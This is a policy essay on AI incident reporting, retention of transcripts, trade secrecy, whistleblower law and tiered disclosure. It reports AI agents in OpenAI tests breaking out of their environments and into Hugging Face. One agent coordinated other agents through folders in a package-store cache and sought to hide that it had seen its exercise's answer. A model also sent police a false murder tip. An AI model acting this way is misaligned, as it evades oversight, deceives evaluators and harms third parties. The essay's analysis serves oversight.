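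Storing text is cheap. If a developer had 481 million transcripts, the number Anthropic scanned, and they averaged 100,000 tokens at about four bytes each, they would take up roughly 190 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte a month, storage would cost about $4,000 a month before backups. Models and test environments take up more space, and some transcripts contain personal data that a company should not keep indefinitely. A one-year minimum retention period for records of tests and internal runs would have covered every delay in detection with known dates in 2026, including Anthropic's January break-in. Developers could keep records linked to a report for longer, as under the EU's Code.

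The company would keep these records, and the regulator would ask for only the few it needed. Staff without special knowledge of AI could read most reports first, checking whether the danger was continuing and whether the company had told the victim. They could also record when the incident happened, when it was detected, when notice was given, and which safeguard failed. After a few dozen reports, this data would show whether companies were finding incidents faster and which safeguards failed most often.

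Staff could then pass a report to an agency with the right expertise. Wei and Heim describe the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of many kinds of incidents, from chemical spills to railway accidents, and sends each to the responsible agency. Ziosi and colleagues list the sorting of incident reports among the choices California still has to make.

A full investigation is much more expensive. METR used three people, six days on site and about $400,000 in computing credits to study one part of the Hugging Face breach. A state office would have to choose its cases and probably hire outsiders. Kolt and colleagues list four qualities that a government recipient needs: information security, technical competence, the authority and resources to act, and independence. METR had the technical competence but no legal authority, and Cal OES has some authority but cannot demand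 logs. A regulator could contract with an outside investigator to combine authority with competence, if the law also gave the regulator access to the records.

The Frontier Model Forum is right that governments should build this capacity while they expand reporting. The Institute for Security and Technology made a similar point about a proposal for mandatory federal testing before release, which would let a developer release its model anyway if the government missed its deadline. Such a requirement works only if the agency has enough staff to finish the tests on time. Incident reports have one advantage over these tests, because staff can read a preserved transcript later, when they have time.

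### Reporting by people outside the frontier companies

GovAI and the Frontier Model Forum both focus on the companies that train the most capable models. The Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, argues that this focus leaves out a growing share of the risk. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) responds to New York's law, which identifies frontier models by the money and computing power spent on training them. The paper proposes looking instead at how much autonomy an agent has, where people use it and which tools it can reach.

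In one of their examples, University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. The worm changed its strategy as it spread. No developer would have a transcript of such an attack, because an open model can run without the developer's servers. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from the whole supply chain, including the businesses that build agents and the organisations that use them.

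They also question how reliable developers' reports are. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, can give the model an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and they say there is no reliable scientific way to minimise this. They call for common standards for reports and investigations, cheaper ways to report, and strong rules on conflicts of interest.

Evidence from other industries supports wider reporting. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a product problem told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. If AI users behave similarly, a regulator that hears only from developers will miss much of what goes wrong in ordinary use.

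A wider duty would be harder to enforce because a small business may not know that its agent has misbehaved. It would also lead thousands of inexperienced reporters to send many complaints about ordinary bugs. Developers would still be the only source for most failures during training and testing. A voluntary channel for users and victims would avoid most of these problems. California already has one in the Cal OES portal, but the office does not have to review what the public sends. New York could improve on this by requiring its new office to read reports from the public and compare them with developers' filings.

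## Commercial confidentiality and what may be withheld

On 10 August 2026 Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the summer's break-ins, including OpenAI's logs. OpenAI replied on 31 August and pointed to its own accounts, the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, and reports from Hugging Face and JFrog. It released no logs. Casar (2026) called the answer insufficient in a second letter on 2 September, and the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) said that Anthropic's answer also fell short. An individual member of Congress cannot compel a company to reply, so OpenAI could decide what to withhold.

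### Five reasons to withhold records

Most of the reasons a company might give for withholding records are better arguments against publishing them than against showing them to a regulator. The most familiar reason is to protect trade secrets, which are information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A transcript can contain several, including reasoning text that a rival could train on and clues to how the developer trained its model. These would stay secret if the company showed the transcript to a regulator with a duty of confidentiality, unless the regulator leaked it, but publication would destroy the secrecy permanently.

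A transcript of a break-in can also serve as instructions for repeating it. This is a good reason to delay publication until the system's owner has fixed the weakness, but a regulator may need the details at once to warn others who use the same software. The regulator then has to keep those details secure. In January 2024 an intruder got into an online tool where CISA kept security assessments of chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken data, but the breach is a reason to let officials read the most dangerous passages at the company without keeping copies.

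Agents can pick up personal data from the systems they enter, often about people who have never used the developer's products. Their names should stay out of anything published. A regulator seldom needs them either, because it can usually work from the number of files an agent opened and the kind of data in them. Privacy therefore justifies removing names from the records a regulator receives, but not withholding the records.

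A company can invoke legal privilege against both kinds of disclosure. In the United States, privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice, and related rules protect material prepared for a lawsuit. If a company shows a privileged document to a regulator, most US courts will hold that it has lost the privilege against private plaintiffs too. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, and an existing transcript doesn't become privileged because somebody sends it to a lawyer. An investigator's report may not be privileged either. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had overseen the work, but the court found that the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway.

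Congress lets banks give privileged documents to their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else. A similar rule for AI developers would remove one reason to keep a lawyer-led investigation from a regulator.

The last reason is fear of lawsuits and penalties, which Hoefer describes as a drawback of candour. This fear discourages publication, and discourages reporting to a regulator even more if the regulator can impose fines. It is realistic, since California sued OpenAI less than three months after the company published its technical report. But it is a poor reason to let a company withhold evidence, because protecting a company from the consequences of its own failure is not a public interest in the way that protecting patients' data is. The fear is still a reason to think carefully about how regulators and courts may use reports.

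### Distillation and the companies' case

The companies' best argument concerns distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. In a joint advisory of September 2026, NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests. The agencies say the campaigns began by late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but say the six companies broke the American developers' terms of use and hid where their requests came from.

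Reasoning text is especially valuable for distillation. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (February 2026) had already described it as a prime target. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* explains that reasoning text teaches the new model a method of working as well as facts. According to the same article, DeepSeek prompted models to write out their reasoning step by step, although the providers restrict access to it. MiniMax reportedly redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

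If OpenAI published every transcript from the Hugging Face breach, rivals would get this kind of text without having to disguise anything. The roughly 1,300 transcripts METR studied would contain 1.3 billion tokens if they averaged a million each, and many were longer. That total approaches the scale of extraction the agencies describe, although much of the text would be computer output. Most of the agents also ran on a research model that nobody outside OpenAI could query, so rivals had no other way to obtain its reasoning.

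This is a convincing case against publishing the complete set, but a much weaker one against publishing excerpts. The passages of raw reasoning in METR's report, for example, contain far too little text to train a competitive model. A short passage can still reveal a fact about training, but an editor can remove that fact and leave the rest. Anthropic published the full transcript of its PyPI case, so it evidently considered that much disclosure acceptable for a single run.

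The argument is weak if the regulator keeps the transcripts secure. NSA and CISA, two of the agencies that issued the warning, also asked developers, in the October guidance they helped write, to notify the government of control incidents. They evidently think a company can keep its models' reasoning from rivals and still tell officials what went wrong.

### The case for letting someone else choose the evidence

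Casar objects to letting the company choose the evidence. "Providing hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release," he wrote to OpenAI. A company under investigation has a stake in which evidence of its failure others see. Even if it acts in good faith, it can leave out something important, as OpenAI apparently did in its first selection for METR.

Several of Casar's unanswered questions need only a number or a yes or no. He asked how often OpenAI's models had obtained unauthorised internet access from training or test environments, how many times in the past year an internal model had acted outside its limits, and whether OpenAI had told any government agency about the breach. A rival could not train a model on the answers, so trade secrecy is a weak ground for withholding them, whatever OpenAI's actual reason was.

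A regulator who sees only logs and transcripts may miss other evidence, such as employees' warnings to executives. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that 20 House Democrats, including Casar, sent to OpenAI on 29 October. Citing The New York Times, the letter says that two employees warned executives months before the breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. According to the letter, OpenAI's August reply to Casar did not mention these warnings.

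Casar's demand to release the logs goes too far, because they could contain stolen credentials, Hugging Face's private code and usable attack methods. But an outsider can choose the evidence without publishing all of it. A regulator could select the records, then hear the company's requests for redactions.

### What the laws protect and leave exposed

California's SB 53 has separate rules for documents that companies publish and reports that they send to the state. In published documents, such as its safety framework, a developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and reports from employees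 under SB 53 are exempt from the state's public-records law.

Martinez (2025) points out that the redaction rule covers only the developer's own trade secrets, but a developer may also have promised to keep a supplier's or customer's secrets. Such agreements usually allow disclosures required by law, but some disclosures under SB 53 are discretionary. The developer could argue that it must redact the other company's secrets to comply with trade-secret law, though Martinez thinks it is uncertain how much redaction this argument would justify.

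The statute published by the New York State Senate also exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from the state's public-records law, and the exemption still applies when the state office passes a report to another government body. Neither state's annual public-safety summary may include information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

These exemptions don't bind federal agencies, so if California sends a report to one, someone can request it there under federal law. The exemptions also don't stop a court from ordering a company to produce its own records. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could therefore give the attorney general transcripts that Cal OES has no power to demand, though OpenAI could ask the judge to keep them confidential.

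The federal Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. This exemption would be the main protection for a near miss that a company reported to NIST under the October guidance. NIST would still have to release any part it could reasonably separate from the protected text, and could not use the exemption to withhold information from Congress. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that information is not "commercial" merely because its release would hurt a business. The exemption might therefore not cover an embarrassing fact, such as the date when a company's staff first noticed an intrusion.

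The US cyber-incident reporting law, CIRCIA, gives reports much stronger protection in court. Nobody may obtain a report to CISA from the company during a lawsuit or use it as evidence, and the same applies to documents created solely to prepare it. Regulators generally may not base enforcement action on information they obtained only through the report, and filing it does not waive privilege. A plaintiff can still seek the logs and transcripts, because the company created them for other purposes. If a company fails to report and CISA subpoenas it, CISA may pass the answers to prosecutors or regulators. CIRCIA also covers only cyber incidents, so it would not protect a company's report that its model had sent police a false murder tip.

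Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. However, they may share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed confidentiality arrangements. The public can request documents from the Commission under the EU's access rules, but the Commission may refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A journalist could argue that a serious AI incident meets that test, but would probably struggle to obtain a transcript while an investigation was open.

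### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

These laws protect records that a company hands over, but investigators also learn much from conversations with its staff. At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, in which Balesni also took part.

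OpenAI said on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but gave no details of the violations.

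More specific allegations appeared later in the month. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Constantin writes that the company reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research and was one of the three people who had read the transcripts in August. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

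Their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gives a separate explanation for each of them:

- **Korbak** followed the policies as they stood while OpenAI was still developing rules for an unprecedented investigation. According to ABC News, he wrote on X that OpenAI had cited the way he communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job.
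- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable by monitors. He coordinated with board members and executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing material.
- **Wang** had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

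The letter also denies that they were the source of a press leak about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. It says OpenAI never raised with them a rumoured allegation about a board-level memo, so they had no chance to answer it.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right because OpenAI has not published the evidence. Both could be partly true, since a company can have a clear general policy on sensitive information while its staff are unsure how it applies to an outside investigation. If messages disappeared, the best evidence of what the researchers had shared was lost too.

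Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could make other employees more cautious with investigators. METR's work in August depended on staff who answered questions and explained how they had selected the transcripts. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep Sam Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. With written rules, staff would know what they could share, and the company could enforce a limit that staff had seen in advance.

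The House Democrats went further and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Unless the promise limited who could receive that information, it might protect someone who sent model designs to a competitor.

### What whistleblower law covers

SB 53's protections for employees are in a new chapter of California's Labor Code. They apply to staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that probably included at least some of the three researchers. A developer may not punish such an employee for giving information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the information reveals a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53.

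METR and Redwood Research are private organisations not on the list of recipients, so the chapter would give little help to an employee dismissed solely for talking to them, even about a serious danger. An employee who had also raised the danger with a manager would have a better case. If the employee showed that this protected disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

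Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Federal trade-secret law separately gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This immunity doesn't extend to independent evaluators.

EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They protect reports to authorities and, in limited circumstances such as an imminent danger to the public, disclosures to the press. They might not protect someone who works in San Francisco. A US legislature could protect such workers by letting the regulator accredit evaluators and treating a confidential disclosure to one of them like a disclosure to the regulator.

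### Ways to disclose part of a record

The available remedies deal with different reasons for secrecy, so a government would need to combine several of them.

| Remedy | What it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading on company premises | Trade secrets, personal data and attack methods | The company may control the time and tools available, and investigators may have no copy to return to. |
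| Redactions with a statement of what was removed | The same information in a published report | Readers must trust whoever writes the statement. |
| Tiered access | Trade secrets and attack methods | A company may try to put every embarrassing record in the most restricted tier. |
| Delayed publication | Weaknesses that the owner has not yet repaired | A delay without an end date can become permanent. |
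| Aggregated public summaries | Trade secrets and the identity of companies | With only a few incidents, a summary may reveal very little or identify the company anyway. |
| Safe harbours | Companies that fear lawsuits or penalties | A broad promise may also protect a careless company. |

Redaction works best when someone other than the company describes what was removed. Under SB 53, the developer describes its own redactions, whereas the METR investigators wrote their own statement about what OpenAI had removed. A regulator could combine the two approaches by having the company propose and justify redactions, then reading the full text and deciding which to allow.

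Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. An AI regulator could delay publication for a similar period at first, extend it if the repair proved difficult, and require the company to tell the affected owner immediately.

Safe harbours need the most care, because they remove some of the pressure on companies to prevent incidents. GovAI recommends trialling them, which is sensible because there is little evidence about how they affect AI companies. A trial could follow CIRCIA by keeping the report itself out of court while leaving logs and transcripts available to plaintiffs. It could also require companies to report promptly and preserve the evidence, and exclude any company that had concealed an incident. Aviation has a similar arrangement for pilots who report their mistakes within 10 days.

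### One agent's transcript

A real transcript makes tiered access easier to judge. About ten hours after agents set up their main message board at OpenAI, a new agent joined and began coordinating the others. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. The agent was looking for a way to make an illegitimate answer appear legitimate and to hide that it had already seen the answer to its exercise.

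The last column of the table shows what METR published about this agent. The other two show what a regulator and other developers could receive under tiered access.

| Part of the record | Regulator | Other developers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the agent | The full text | Enough of the wording to build a similar test | A description |
| The name the agent chose | The full name | The first part | The first part, since OpenAI removed the rest as intellectual property |
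| Reasoning about how to organise the others | All of it, in order | Relevant passages, with sensitive wording paraphrased | Short quotations, such as "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts" |
| Assignments to other agents | Every message and its estimated time | The pattern, with examples | Estimates and examples |
| Information about the model's training | Whatever bears on the cause | None | None about this agent |
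| Any working passwords | The account concerned, with the password masked | None | None |

The regulator could check whether the published quotations were representative and judge whether the missing part of the name was a real secret. METR replaced that part with "big", so it may have been a number that hinted at the scale of OpenAI's tests.

Other developers would benefit most from knowing how the message board worked. Agents left messages by creating folders in the cache of a package store, a service they all used to install software. METR published this detail, which reveals little about OpenAI's models and lets any company with a similar store check whether its own agents can do the same.

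### Customers' conversations

The transcripts discussed so far record a developer's own tests. Customers' conversations with a chatbot need stronger protection, because people may discuss their health, marriages or legal problems in them. A rule that required companies to keep every test transcript for a year should not automatically apply to these conversations.

Courts can already order companies to hand over such conversations. In November 2025, a judge in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers ordered OpenAI to disclose 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The users were not parties to the case.

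A company may also have to decide whether a conversation is dangerous enough to report to police. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account over messages about gun violence. It considered alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but concluded the messages did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. In February 2026 the person behind the account carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and OpenAI contacted the police afterwards. It later changed its criteria for referring accounts to police and said it would have referred this one under the new criteria.

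OpenAI had a legitimate reason to hesitate, since with a low threshold for reporting it would send police the private conversations of many people who were writing fiction or venting anger. Anthropic had no comparable reason in the case of the false tip in Philadelphia, because the tip came from its own test and telling the police did not expose any customer's private life.

Records are hardest to classify when a customer's agent breaks into someone else's system, because the transcript contains both the customer's instructions and evidence of what the agent did. The developer could immediately tell the victim and the regulator what the agent did, without naming the customer or including unrelated conversation. If investigators needed to know whether the customer had ordered the break-in, they could seek a court order for the instructions and the customer's identity.
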